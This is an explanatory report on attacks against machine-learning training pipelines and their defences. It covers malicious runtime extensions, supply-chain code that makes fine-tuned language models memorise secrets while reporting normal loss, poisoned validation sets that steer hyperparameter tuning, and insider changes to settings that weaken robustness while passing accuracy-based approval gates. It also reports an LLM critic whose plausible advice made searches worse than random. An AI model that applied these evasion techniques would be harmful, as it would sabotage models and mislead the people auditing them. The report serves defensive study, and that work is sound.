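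Engineers can't easily spot the extension by inspecting the operations the runtime carries out, either. The compiler merges and rearranges them, so they differ from the original program even when nothing is wrong, and nobody publishes a correct version for comparison. The researchers also trained a detector on timing and activity statistics from 300 executions, half of them under attack, but it did no better than guessing.

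The loss curve can be misleading too. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that tampers with the code developers often download along with a model's weights. During fine-tuning, the code adds a second gradient that makes the model memorise passwords and other secrets in the training data. The program still reports exactly the loss it would have computed without the attack.

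### Where the attack would be harder

The company has to install the malicious extension first, and the experiments in *(A)iSpy* don't show how likely that is. Many developers do run strangers' code, though. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run code supplied by the uploader.

The extension's access also depends on the framework. ONNX Runtime's training software exposes the gradients by name between their computation and the weight update, which makes them easy to change. In PyTorch, malicious code has to attach to particular parts of the model and has no overall view. An extension for TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained models, can read only the inputs of its own operation and is not used in training.

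The team developed the main attacks in ordinary Python scripts, then repeated some of them in ONNX Runtime. The backdoor results were identical to the decimal place because both versions started from the same trained model and used the same data and random seed. The repeated tests show that the attack works in ONNX Runtime, but they don't independently confirm the success rates. The backdoor tests used only small image models. The largest language model tested had 7 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the extension would work unnoticed in a run spread across thousands of GPUs.

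### Restricting what extensions can reach

A company can disable the extension interfaces it doesn't use and give each remaining extension access only to what it needs. For example, an extension that rearranges operations before training doesn't need permission to change gradients later.

Rahaman and colleagues recommend such rules but haven't built them. They expect this to be difficult because legitimate extensions perform many of the same operations as malicious ones. Extensions are also fast because they work directly on values in memory, and they would lose much of that speed if those values had to be copied across a protective barrier. The bank may not need that speed, because its fraud model is probably small enough to train without outside extensions.

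### Repeating the run on separate software

A company can also have someone else repeat the training and compare the results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to do this when a customer pays another firm to train a model. The trainer saves a hash of the weights at regular intervals, and an auditor repeats the run and does the same. If the final hashes differ, a binary search through the saved hashes finds where the runs first diverged, which takes about 17 comparisons even with 78,000 hashes.

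However, two honest runs on different types of GPU usually produce different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. Rounded to three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the same numbers in a different order, 0.4 + 0.4 gives 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. Different GPUs add in different orders, and the small discrepancies grow during training. Some earlier methods allowed for this by accepting weights that were close enough, but other researchers then found ways to forge the evidence within the permitted margin.

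Srivastava and colleagues compute with extra digits, round the results, and have the trainer record which way it rounded in doubtful cases so that the auditor can copy those choices. The method produced identical weights on three types of GPU for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

The trainer needed 20% to 40% more time than ordinary training takes, and the auditor, who has to repeat the whole run, needed 30% to 70% more. For the image model, the rounding records took up at least 91 megabytes per step, or about 7 terabytes over the 78,000 steps of a full run. The auditor needed only about 25 of the recorded choices per step.

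*Verde* (2025) instead handles rounding with a library of operations that give identical results on different hardware. The method compares the work of two or more trainers, so it at least doubles the total computation.

Repeating the training run can reveal tampering only if the auditor's software is clean. If the trainer and the auditor have installed the same malicious extension, their results may agree. The auditor also has to work out the order of the data from the original random seed, because copying the order in which the trainer's loader delivered the examples would reproduce the attack by Shumailov and colleagues without detecting it.

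### Checking a random sample of steps

Repeating only some of the training steps takes much less computation than repeating them all. Liu and Sharma propose a signed record of every step in *Training Witnesses* (2026), containing short fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the update. A checking program repeats randomly chosen steps and compares the results with the record. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

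If the program checks a share *p* of the steps and an attacker has altered *k* of them, the probability of checking at least one altered step is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The extension in *(A)iSpy* inserted its poisoned image into at least 200 batches. Checking 1% of the steps would include at least one poisoned batch about 87% of the time. An attack that altered only one step would escape this check 99% of the time.

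The fingerprints help detect changes made between steps. The weights at the end of one step should match those at the start of the next, and the published model should match the last record. Stealing hyperparameters through the weights involves changing the weights after training, so these comparisons should expose it if the recording program took its last fingerprint before the change.

Liu and Sharma designed the system to catch dishonest trainers, and they assume that nobody can forge or modify the recording program, even though it runs on the trainer's own computer. A company worried about a malicious extension should also repeat the chosen steps on another machine with separately installed software. The two machines will still round differently, but the discrepancies have little time to grow over a single step, so the company can set a narrow tolerance. Noise ten times as large as the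 gradient's normal spread would far exceed it.

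## Hyperparameter tuning on poisoned data

A company can repeat every training step on clean software and still get a poor model if it chose the hyperparameters using poisoned data. Tuning on a clean validation set can undo some of the damage from poisoned training data, but if an attacker has altered the validation set, tuning selects settings that suit the attacker and still produces an excellent score. The evidence comes from researchers' experiments, and no real attack on tuning seems to have become public.

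### Tuning as two problems, one inside the other

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, so that a few odd examples can't pull the weights very far. For each value of its strength, *λ*, the tuning program finds the weights *w* that make the training loss plus the penalty as small as possible. It keeps the *λ* whose model has the lowest loss on the validation set. If *T* is the training loss, *V* the validation loss and ‖*w*‖ the length of the list of weights, the two levels are

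- inner level: *ŵ*(*λ*) is the *w* that minimises *T*(*w*) + *λ*‖*w*‖²
- outer level: choose the *λ* that minimises *V*(*ŵ*(*λ*))

An attacker who can poison the training data adds a set of points *P*, and the trained weights then depend on *P* as well as *λ*. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, treat this as a contest over a single number:

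min over *λ*, max over *P*, of *V*(*ŵ*(*λ*, *P*))

The defender adjusts *λ* to lower the validation loss, and the attacker adjusts the poisoned points to raise it. Finding the exact solution is generally impractical, so the method approximates it. It trains the model for a limited number of steps, then works backwards through those steps to find how a small change in each poisoned point, or in *λ*, would affect the validation loss. It then moves the points in the direction that raises the loss and *λ* in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process 120 to 180 times. This produces a strong attack, though not necessarily the strongest possible.

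### An example with five data points

Ridge regression, which fits a line under this kind of penalty, is simple enough to do by hand. For a line through the origin, *y* = *wx*, the best weight is

*w* = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + *λ*)

Suppose the training data are four clean points, all at (1, 1). With *λ* = 0, *w* = 4 / 4 = 1, which is the correct slope. An attacker adds one point at (2, 6). This raises Σ*xy* to 16 and Σ*x*² to 8, so *w* = 16 / (8 + *λ*). With *λ* = 0, the slope is now 2.

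If the defender re-tunes with a clean validation point at (1, 1), the best choice is *λ* = 8, because the line then predicts 16 / (8 + 8) = 1 and the poison does no harm. If the attacker has changed the validation point to (1, 2), tuning selects *λ* = 0, which gives a validation error of zero even though the line predicts 2 where the right answer is 1.

| Training data | Validation point | *λ* | *w* | Reported squared error | True squared error |
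|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 1) | 0, tuned | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned | (1, 1) | 0, kept from before | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Poisoned | (1, 1) | 8, re-tuned | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned | (1, 2), tampered | 0, re-tuned | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Poison removed | (1, 1) | 8, kept from before | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A hyperparameter setting that counteracts poisoned data harms the model once the poisoned records are removed. A company that deletes those records and retrains with its saved hyperparameters would get a slope of 4 / 12 = 1/3. It also has to re-tune after cleaning the data.

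Some teams have no separate validation set and use cross-validation, in which each part of the training data serves once as the validation set. This gives no protection in the example. If each of the five points is held out in turn, the squared errors add up to about 21.2 at *λ* = 0 and 28.4 at *λ* = 8, and no other value of *λ* gives a lower total than *λ* = 0. The poisoned point causes this, because a flatter line misses it by more when it is held out.

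A well-informed attacker would replace (2, 6) with a point such as (2, −2), which is equally far from the true line but below it. Regularisation shrinks *w* towards zero, so it can correct a slope that is too steep but not one that is too shallow. The new point makes Σ*xy* zero, so *w* = 0 for every *λ* ≥ 0, and the squared error is 1 even with a clean validation point. Researchers measuring how much re-tuning helps therefore have to let the attacker plan for it.

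### Regularisation in the experiments

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did this on three classification tasks: telling 0 from 8 in handwritten digits (MNIST), trousers from pullovers in pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), and aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. Each task had 5,000 training examples, of which the attacker replaced up to 1,750, or 35%. The clean validation set had 500 examples, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The attacker knew everything, including the validation set, which the researchers concede is unrealistic in most cases.

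They tested logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input, with four ways of setting *λ*:

- With no regularisation, test error rose sharply as the share of poison grew.
- With *λ* tuned on clean data and then left alone, the attack was also very effective.
- With a very large fixed *λ*, the error rose only moderately, but the model was less accurate when there was no attack, especially on CIFAR-10.
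- With *λ* re-tuned on the clean validation set, the error also rose only moderately, and without an attack the model did about as well as the unregularised one.

Small neural networks gave similar results, though the team did not try tuning them on clean data because it would have taken too much computation. Regularisation helped the networks even more than it helped logistic regression, probably because a more flexible model gives the attacker more to distort.

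The study's first version, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020), reports results for a neural network that distinguished dogs from fish, using 512 training examples and 171 validation examples. With almost no regularisation, test error reached 12% when 16.6% of the training data were poisoned. With re-tuning, the error rose moderately and levelled off once about 10% of the training data were poisoned.

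The re-tuned *λ* also rose with the share of poison before levelling off. A company that logs *λ* at every retraining could inspect the newest data after a sudden jump. This is a weak signal, because careless labelling can also require stronger regularisation. Another possible sign of poisoning is that different inputs now have the largest weights. In the experiments, poisoned models gave more weight to less relevant inputs, and regularisation reduced but did not prevent this shift.

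### When a fixed setting exaggerates the attack

Earlier researchers had found that regularisation gave little protection. For example, a 2015 study by Xiao and colleagues held *λ* constant however much poison the attacker added, and all its classifiers proved very vulnerable. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider this conclusion too pessimistic. Tuning on clean data usually gives little reason to choose a large *λ*, so such a study tests the attack on a weakly regularised model and does not adjust *λ* as poison is added. In the ridge example, the study would report a squared error of 1, although re-tuning *λ* would bring the error back to 0.

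The criticism holds only if the defender re-tunes. Trying 30 settings takes about 30 times as much computation as training once, so a company may well tune a model when it first builds it and reuse the settings at every retraining. For that company, the older results are about right. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) recommends that organisations training on untrusted data adjust their hyperparameters regularly.

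Newer work often leaves tuning out as well. In the usual formulation, used for example in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), the attacker maximises the validation loss and the defender only trains the model. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) presents an attack of this type that outperforms the best earlier one by an order of magnitude. The attack optimises only the poisoned images, so the result doesn't show how well a defender could do by re-tuning.

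The same gap appears in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026), which is about attackers who try to avoid notice. Defences such as TRIM discard the training points that the model fits worst. The stealthy attacker therefore maximises

*α* × damage − (1 − *α*) × risk of detection

where a lower *α* means more caution. The team tested three defences on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances. Against the most cautious attacks, most of the defences made predictions worse than having no defence at all, because they discarded genuine points and kept the poison.

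In ridge regression, for example, adding four poisoned points at (1, 2) to the four clean ones gives *w* = 12 / 8 = 1.5. Every point is now 0.5 away from the line, so a filter based on errors can't separate the poisoned points from the clean ones. Tuning on a trusted validation point at (1, 1) would still select *λ* = 4 and restore the correct slope. Re-tuning might therefore counter some of the poisoning that filters miss, but the 2026 attack wasn't designed to test this, and an attacker could again push the slope down instead of up.

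### How far the defence depends on trusted data

Re-tuning needs validation data that the attacker can't change. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that cross-validation on poisoned data removes the benefit of re-tuning, because both the training and validation sets contain poisoned examples. The hypothetical bank has the same problem if it takes its validation set from the same records as its training data.

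The trusted set can be small, and a larger one isn't always better. In the team's tests of logistic regression with re-tuning, smaller sets gave lower test error on the digits and the clothes, while larger sets gave lower error on CIFAR-10. The attacker used the validation data to design the poison, so extra data also helped the attacker. An attacker who couldn't see the set would lose this advantage, so the bank has a reason to keep it secret as well as unaltered.

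Even 500 trustworthy examples could be hard for the bank to collect. The experiments used balanced classes, but fraud is rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 500 contains no fraud about 61% of the time. The bank would have to add known frauds, which are the ones its detector or customers noticed. A *λ* tuned on them might do little to help the detector catch frauds that nobody notices.

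*Hyperparameter Tuning Through Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization* (Apaydin Ustun, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious way to tune with very little data. Several sets of weights may fit a small training set about equally well, and ordinary tuning in effect assumes that training will find the one that does best on the validation set. The cautious method instead judges each *λ* by the set that does worst. With five training examples and ten for validation, ordinary tuning did hardly better than guessing, and the cautious method did significantly better. It also helped when the test data had changed, but it wasn't tested on poisoned training data, so its value against this attack is unproven.

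The bank can detect a tampered validation set if it stores a second, trusted sample under separate credentials and keeps the tuning program from reading it. In the ridge example, the tampered point gives an error of 0, while an independent point at (1, 1) gives an error of 1. The bank could also detect the change by checking a hash of the validation file, if it computed the hash before the tampering.

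### Tuning one model on the test set

After tuning, a company normally measures the winning model on a test set that neither training nor tuning has used. Even someone with read-only access to that set can favour one candidate by tuning that candidate on it.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the gain from tuning on the test set, which they studied as a common bad habit among researchers, not as an attack. They trained 36,000 models, with eight designs on each of five benchmarks. Each time, they picked the best of 30 random settings, once by validation score and once by test score.

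Tuning on the test set raised the average score by between 0.08 and 2.81 percentage points. On one language benchmark, BERT-base came fifth of eight models with 67.85%. Tuning it on the test set raised its score to 69.60%, enough to overtake two models that had not been tuned this way. Across all five benchmarks, 18 of the 40 models overtook another model when they alone were tuned on the test set, compared with only 2 when every model was.

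An approval gate can't easily detect the cheating from the score, because in 35 of the 40 cases the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A search more sophisticated than random sampling might produce larger gains. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Koleiev and colleagues, in which one model deliberately tuned on test data reached the top ranks of public leaderboards.

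Testing on fresh data removes the advantage. When the team tested its CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 separately collected images, the two ways of tuning gave practically the same accuracy, though they had originally differed by less than 0.2 points. A company can draw a new test sample just before approval, or let only the evaluation program read the test labels. The bank would have to wait weeks for reliable labels on a new sample.

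### Search ranges that decide the result

Whoever chooses which settings to try can influence the outcome, even by accident, without touching any data. Cooper, Lu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) by comparing two optimisers, SGD and Adam, on an image model. They first repeated a well-known experiment that tried several learning rates but left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and SGD was more accurate. The difference practically disappeared when they also tuned one of those settings, *ε*.

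Adam's formula suggests why. For each weight, its step is roughly

learning rate × *m* / (√*v* + *ε*)

where *m* is a running average of the gradient and *v* a running average of its square. The default *ε* is tiny, so the divisor differs from weight to weight. If *ε* is much larger than √*v*, the divisor is almost the same for every weight, and Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum (which also averages recent gradients). Cooper and colleagues eventually searched values of *ε* from 10¹⁰ to 10¹². A range that includes such values lets Adam imitate its rival, so it can hardly finish far behind.

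Tests of statistical significance don't solve the problem because they measure chance variation in results within one search range, and the range isn't chosen at random.

As a safeguard, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that can run as many searches as its time allows and delete any logs it dislikes. A way of drawing conclusions is safe for a time budget *t* if the demon can't use it to produce both a conclusion *p* and its opposite:

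not (◊ₜB*p* and ◊ₜB¬*p*)

Here ◊ₜ means "the demon can bring it about within time *t*" and B means "the reader concludes". One safe method is to split a long random search into *R* groups of *K* trials and accept only a conclusion that every group supports. The researchers prove that this works if

*R* ≥ √(*t* × *e*^(*γK*) / *K*)

where *γ* limits how much the allowed search ranges can differ. If no setting is more than about 1.1 times as likely under one range as under another, *γ* is 0.1. With groups of 10 trials, an honest team then needs about 520 trials to protect itself against a demon with 10,000. If the factor is 2.7, *γ* is 1, and the team needs almost 47,000. The guarantee doesn't cover a case like the Adam experiment at all, because one search never tried values of *ε* that the other did.

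For their own test, they used a looser version. They ran 200 random trials per optimiser, repeatedly drew small samples from the results, and counted how often the samples supported each conclusion. In 79% of the draws, SGD did not beat Adam. A reader who required 75% agreement would accept that result, but a reader who required 80% would conclude nothing, so people should also choose the threshold before they see the results.

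An insider could deliberately make the search range too narrow. In the ridge example with one poisoned point at (2, 6), limiting *λ* to values between 0 and 1 leaves the slope at 16 / 9, or about 1.78, even with a clean validation point. This leaves more evidence than tampering with the validation set, because the reported error of 0.60 is accurate and the chosen *λ* is at the edge of the range. A tuning program can raise an alert whenever the chosen value is at an edge, and a second person can approve the range before the search starts.

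### Few direct attacks on tuning

Hardly any experiments from 2025 or 2026 test attacks on tuning or model selection itself. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how an attacker could alter the score that guides an automated search for model designs, so that the search favours designs with hidden malicious parts that still meet the accuracy target, but it gives no measurements. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) examines the related question of how training settings affect resistance to backdoors when attackers adapt to those settings.

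The experiment closest to a direct attack studies how bad advice affects tuning. Some automated tuning systems ask a language model to comment on the results so far and suggest what to try next. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared such a critic with random search in *The Critic Can Hurt*. Each search could try 8 of 96 combinations of model type, data processing and hyperparameters. They scored the best combination from each search by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

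With advice from a critic, the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, the search did worse than random on seven of eight datasets. The typical loss in AUC was about 0.03, but in the worst case AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Throughout that run, the critic's explanations read well, but the settings it chose kept scoring below the best one already found. Larger critics usually did less harm. The loss also nearly vanished on the three datasets retested with 250 combinations and 20 tries, so the worst figure can't be used to predict the result of a longer search.

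Du and colleagues then deliberately corrupted a good search strategy, so that in each round the search followed it with some probability and otherwise made a bad choice. Random bad choices barely affected the results, even when frequent, because the search always keeps the best result so far and a random choice is no worse than unguided exploration. Choices that steered the search towards poor settings did harm the results, because they used up the limited number of tries.

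In their simplified model, a critic can help only if

*q*(*m* − 1) > *β*

One way to read this is that a share *q* of the suggestions are good and worth *m* random tries each, a share *β* are misleading and worth none, and the rest are worth one each. If 20% are good and worth three tries each, and 30% are misleading, the average suggestion is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1 tries, slightly better than random. If 20% are still good but 50% are misleading, the average falls to 0.9.

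An attacker needs to know which settings perform badly to sabotage a search this way. The researchers knew this because they had trained and scored all the combinations beforehand. The search also depends on accurate validation scores, since an attacker who can falsify them can make it keep a bad result as the best so far. A company can detect harmful advice by running a random search with the same number of tries and comparing the best result from each on data that neither search has used.

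## Training settings that weaken a model without lowering its accuracy

Poisoning the validation set makes the tuning program choose bad hyperparameters, but someone who can edit the configuration file can enter them directly. A large change to the learning rate usually shows in the model's accuracy. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) reports that cutting an image model's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 83%.

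Other changes may not show up in a model's accuracy, which only measures how well it handles ordinary inputs. Some settings affect how easily someone can implant a backdoor during training, or fool the finished model with an altered input, much more than they affect accuracy.

### How much poison a pipeline can withstand

*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) presents a way to measure how well a pipeline resists backdoors when nobody knows which backdoor an attacker will choose. The method plants a simple backdoor in a copy of the training data and looks for the smallest share of poisoned examples that makes the backdoor work.

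Their test backdoor is deliberately easy to learn. Its trigger is a random pattern covering 5% of the input, which the model learns to associate with one label. A real attacker would have little use for such a large trigger, because a patch of that size can fool many models without any poisoning. Subtler triggers need more poisoned examples, so the test gives a rough minimum for how many a realistic attack would need. The researchers call this minimum the resistance point and usually define it as the share of poisoned examples at which the backdoor reaches half its maximum success rate.

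The full method has four steps:

1. Search for the settings that give the best accuracy on clean data. The researchers trained 99 models for this.
2. Find the resistance point for those settings by training 27 models, with between 0.001% and 1% of the data poisoned.
3. Poison twice that share of the data and search again, this time for settings that keep accuracy high and the backdoor's success low. This took 360 models.
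4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings.

Some tuning programs can optimise only one number. For these, the third step maximises

*α* × accuracy − (1 − *α*) × backdoor success

where *α* expresses how much accuracy the engineer would give up. An engineer who would accept a loss of 3 points to bring a backdoor's success down from 100% to 0% would set *α* to 100 / 103, or about 0.97.

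| Task | Accuracy, original and resistant settings | Resistance point, original and resistant settings | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 92.7%, 90.5% | 0.035%, 0.120% | 3.4 times |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8%, 91.4% | 0.031%, 0.121% | 3.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3%, 86.5% | 0.006%, 0.032% | 5.3 times |
| ImageNet | 57.9%, 54.6% | 0.004%, 0.010% | 2.5 times |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 70.2%, 68.9% | 0.402%, 1.566% | 3.9 times |

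Even with the resistant settings, an attacker needs few poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, implanting the test backdoor takes 3 images with the original settings and 16 with the resistant ones. For a more realistic trigger, a single altered pixel, the number rises from 97 to 294. Larger gains in resistance reduced accuracy, by 15 points when the resistance point rose about ninefold and by 42 points when it rose a hundredfold.

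The resistant settings also lower accuracy on rare classes. When the researchers removed 90% of the cats from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, these settings made the model worse at recognising cats. This is expected, because settings that keep a model from learning a few odd examples also make it harder to learn a rare but genuine category. This matters for the hypothetical bank, whose rare class is fraud.

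Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also estimated how much of the variation in their CIFAR-10 results each setting explained. The choice of optimiser explained 36% of the variation in accuracy but only 5% of that in resistance. Momentum, the weight given to past gradients, explained 1% of the variation in accuracy and 7% of that in resistance. They conclude that the settings that matter for accuracy differ from those that matter for resistance.

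The evidence for this is fairly limited, since it comes from one search on one dataset and no single setting explained more than 7% of the variation in resistance. Much of the rest presumably comes from combinations of settings. Still, the evidence suggests that an engineer who tunes only for accuracy has little reason to prefer one momentum value to another, even though the choice affects how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor.

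### Honest participants' settings in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of them. Each trains it on their own data and returns the changes, which the server averages. The server also specifies the hyperparameters, but malicious participants can ignore them.

In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame tested how the honest participants' settings affect four recent backdoor attacks. In their main experiments, 10 of 100 participants were malicious and attacked for 200 rounds. The researchers then continued training without them to see how long the backdoor survived.

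The attacks were less effective when honest participants used a higher learning rate, smaller batches, more weight decay (a form of regularisation) or more passes over their data in each round. Smaller batches and extra passes mean more update steps, so the honest participants change the model more and overwrite the backdoor sooner.

Some of these changes hardly affected accuracy. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 32 changed accuracy by less than 1 point under three of the four attacks. But under A3FL, an attack that keeps adapting its trigger to the changing model, the backdoor's success after the attackers had left fell by 44.7 points. Increasing weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduced the backdoor's success by 35.1 points and lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

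Momentum had no statistically significant effect, although it was the most important single setting for resistance in *Mithridates*. The settings examined here also explained less than a fifth of the variation in the attacks' success. A company therefore can't assume that either study's list of important settings applies to its own pipeline.

The server sends the settings to every participant, so malicious ones can adjust their own in response. In a simulation of this, the attacker searched for the settings that worked best against the recommended ones. With no other defence, A3FL's success rate during the attack fell by only 10.3 points, from 95.6% to about 85%. But after the attackers left, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for only 14 rounds, compared with all 1,000 rounds of the test under the original settings. Accuracy fell by about 3 points.

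Good settings thus help most after an attack has ended. If malicious participants keep contributing, as they could under continuous training, the A3FL attack would still succeed most of the time. Another attack, Chameleon, was much easier to stop. Its success rate during the attack fell from 72.3% to 12.3%, even with an adaptive attacker.

### Doubling the weight decay

Zimmer and Karame studied attacks on trained models, in which an attacker alters an image too slightly for people to notice but enough that the model misclassifies it. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains other models, finds alterations that make them misclassify images, and tries the same altered images on the target. In a query attack, the attacker submits altered images to the target and uses its outputs to refine the alterations, with up to 500 queries in this study. Robust accuracy is the share of altered images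 that the model classifies correctly, and clean accuracy is the share for unaltered images.

Weight decay (*λ*) shrinks every weight a little at each training step by adding a term to the gradient *g* in the basic update:

new *w* = *w* − *η*(*g* + *λw*)

With a learning rate (*η*) of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.001 shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step, and a weight decay of 0.002 shrinks it by 0.02%.

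Changes of this size had large effects on ensembles that averaged the outputs of models trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10. Each row of the table compares two weight decay values in the same system.

| System | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, data split evenly | 0.001, 0.002 | 88%, 89% | 47%, 14% | 48%, 47% |
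| Seven models, data split evenly | 0.0008, 0.008 | 88%, 88% | 55%, 8% | 46%, 44% |
| Five models, data split evenly | 0.0004, 0.004 | 89%, 90% | 51%, 3% | 45%, 46% |
| Seven models, data split unevenly | 0.0008, 0.008 | 86%, 86% | 57%, 19% | 45%, 42% |

In the first row, doubling the weight decay makes the model slightly more accurate and far easier to fool with a transfer attack. A company that tested the model only against the query attack would also miss this.

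Zimmer and Karame attribute the effect to the model's smoothness, meaning how gradually its loss changes as the input changes. More weight decay generally makes a model smoother. The attacker's own models, trained with ordinary settings, also tend to be smooth, so alterations that fool them often transfer to a smooth target. A less smooth model responds differently to the same alterations, but is usually easier to attack through queries. This conflict between resisting transfer attacks and resisting query attacks is clearer with the learning rate than with weight decay. Lowering the learning rate generally helped against transfer attacks, and raising it helped against query attacks.

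Changing the training settings can reduce a model's robustness only if the model would otherwise have some. A single CIFAR-10 model trained with the usual weight decay of 0.0005 had a clean accuracy of 95% and no robustness to the transfer attack. Reducing the weight decay to 0.000004 raised its robust accuracy to 41% but lowered its clean accuracy to 87%, an obvious drop.

The effect may also be much smaller on other data. On ImageNet, the researchers varied only the learning rate. Increasing it from 0.01 to 0.4 raised clean accuracy from 65% to 67% and lowered robust accuracy against the transfer attack from 14% to 11%.

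More regularisation can make a model more or less secure, depending on the attack. It limited the damage from poisoned data in the tuning experiments and helped remove backdoors in federated learning, but here it made models easier to fool. An insider could truthfully cite those two benefits to justify a change intended to make a model easier to fool.

### Whether an attacker could exploit this

One can infer from these results that an attacker with write access to the settings could make a model less secure without lowering its accuracy, but the researchers did not demonstrate this. In all three studies the defender chooses the settings, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explicitly assume a trusted training environment. They also knew of no public case of a backdoor attack on a model in production.

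Suppose an insider changes the weight decay of the seven-model system from 0.001 to 0.002. The accuracy measured at the approval gate rises from 88% to 89%, but a partner outside the company can now fool the system with 86% of altered images, up from 53%.

If a company has adopted settings that resist poisoning, someone could also weaken its model by restoring the old ones, which would raise accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy would rise by almost 3 points, and an attacker would need 3 poisoned images instead of 16 to implant the test backdoor. A gate that blocks only drops in accuracy would let the change through.

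Such a change does no harm until somebody attacks the weakened model, and an insider with broad access could probably do more damage directly. The advantage of changing the settings is that it requires no malicious code or altered data and looks like ordinary tuning.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which an attacker edits the training settings and a team tries to notice. The closest experiment is in *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023). Dropout is a form of regularisation that randomly switches off a share of a network's units at each training step. The attacker leaves that share at its approved value but changes the code so that it no longer picks the units at random.

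In one test on CIFAR-100, precision for one class fell from 81.7% to 47.1% with no loss of overall accuracy. More than half of the images the model assigned to that class belonged to other classes. The dropout rate is unchanged, so a review of the settings would not reveal the problem, but a hash of the installed software would expose the altered code.

An attacker can also alter the training data to weaken a model without lowering its accuracy. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) describes altered training images that made a model less robust while its accuracy on ordinary images rose.

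For language models, the evidence is less complete. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on seemingly harmless examples became more harmful at learning rates above 0.00005, before the increase leveled off. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), engineers usually choose fine-tuning settings by how well the model does its task, so they could overlook such an effect. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers have generally not studied how the learning rate affects safety, and that earlier studies disagree about whether more epochs make a model more or less harmful.

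### Reviewing the settings

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) lists changed hyperparameters as a threat but does not test the attack. It recommends protecting intermediate results against tampering and keeping thorough logs of training. It assumes the attacker has full access to the developer's IT infrastructure, but an ordinary data scientist's account would be enough if it can edit the configuration file.

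Version control and a second approver can protect these settings, as they do the data mix, as long as the company also logs the values the optimiser actually used. Repeating the run on clean software wouldn't reveal the tampering, since an auditor who used the same altered settings would get the same weak model.

Most reviewers would approve a request to raise the weight decay from 0.001 to 0.002, because the change looks harmless and comes with a small gain in accuracy. They would need to see the robust accuracy for both values to have a reason to object.

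Re-tuning the model automatically at every retraining is useful against poisoned data, but it makes review even harder because the settings change regularly and one more change doesn't stand out. The second person should approve both what the search optimises and the range of values it can try, and the company should check that the chosen values came from the search.

### Testing robustness before release

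The approval gate can also measure robustness directly. With 1,000 altered images, chance typically moves robust accuracy by less than 2 points, so the drop from 47% to 14% would be obvious. The company should test each version with the same attacks, including both transfer and query attacks, so that the results are comparable.

To check resistance to poisoning, the bank can repeat the audit from *Mithridates* whenever the settings change. Training the audit's 27 models would take about four hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and about three days for ImageNet. The bank's fraud model probably takes less compute to train, but the method has only been demonstrated on images and text, so the bank would first have to design a trigger suited to payment records.

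A model that is robust on average can still have weak spots. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) looks for them by giving wrong labels to a few training images that lie close to the boundary between two classes, then checking after training whether a slight alteration makes the model return to the correct label. In one model trained to resist altered images, an ordinary attack succeeded 36.8% of the time, but the model returned to the correct label for 91.1% of the mislabelled images it had learned.

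The second figure, 91%, comes from images the researchers picked because they were fragile, so it doesn't apply to ordinary images. The alteration also pushes each image towards its true class, which is probably easier than pushing it away. A company could still compare the figure between versions, using a separate test model to keep the wrong labels out of the one it deploys.

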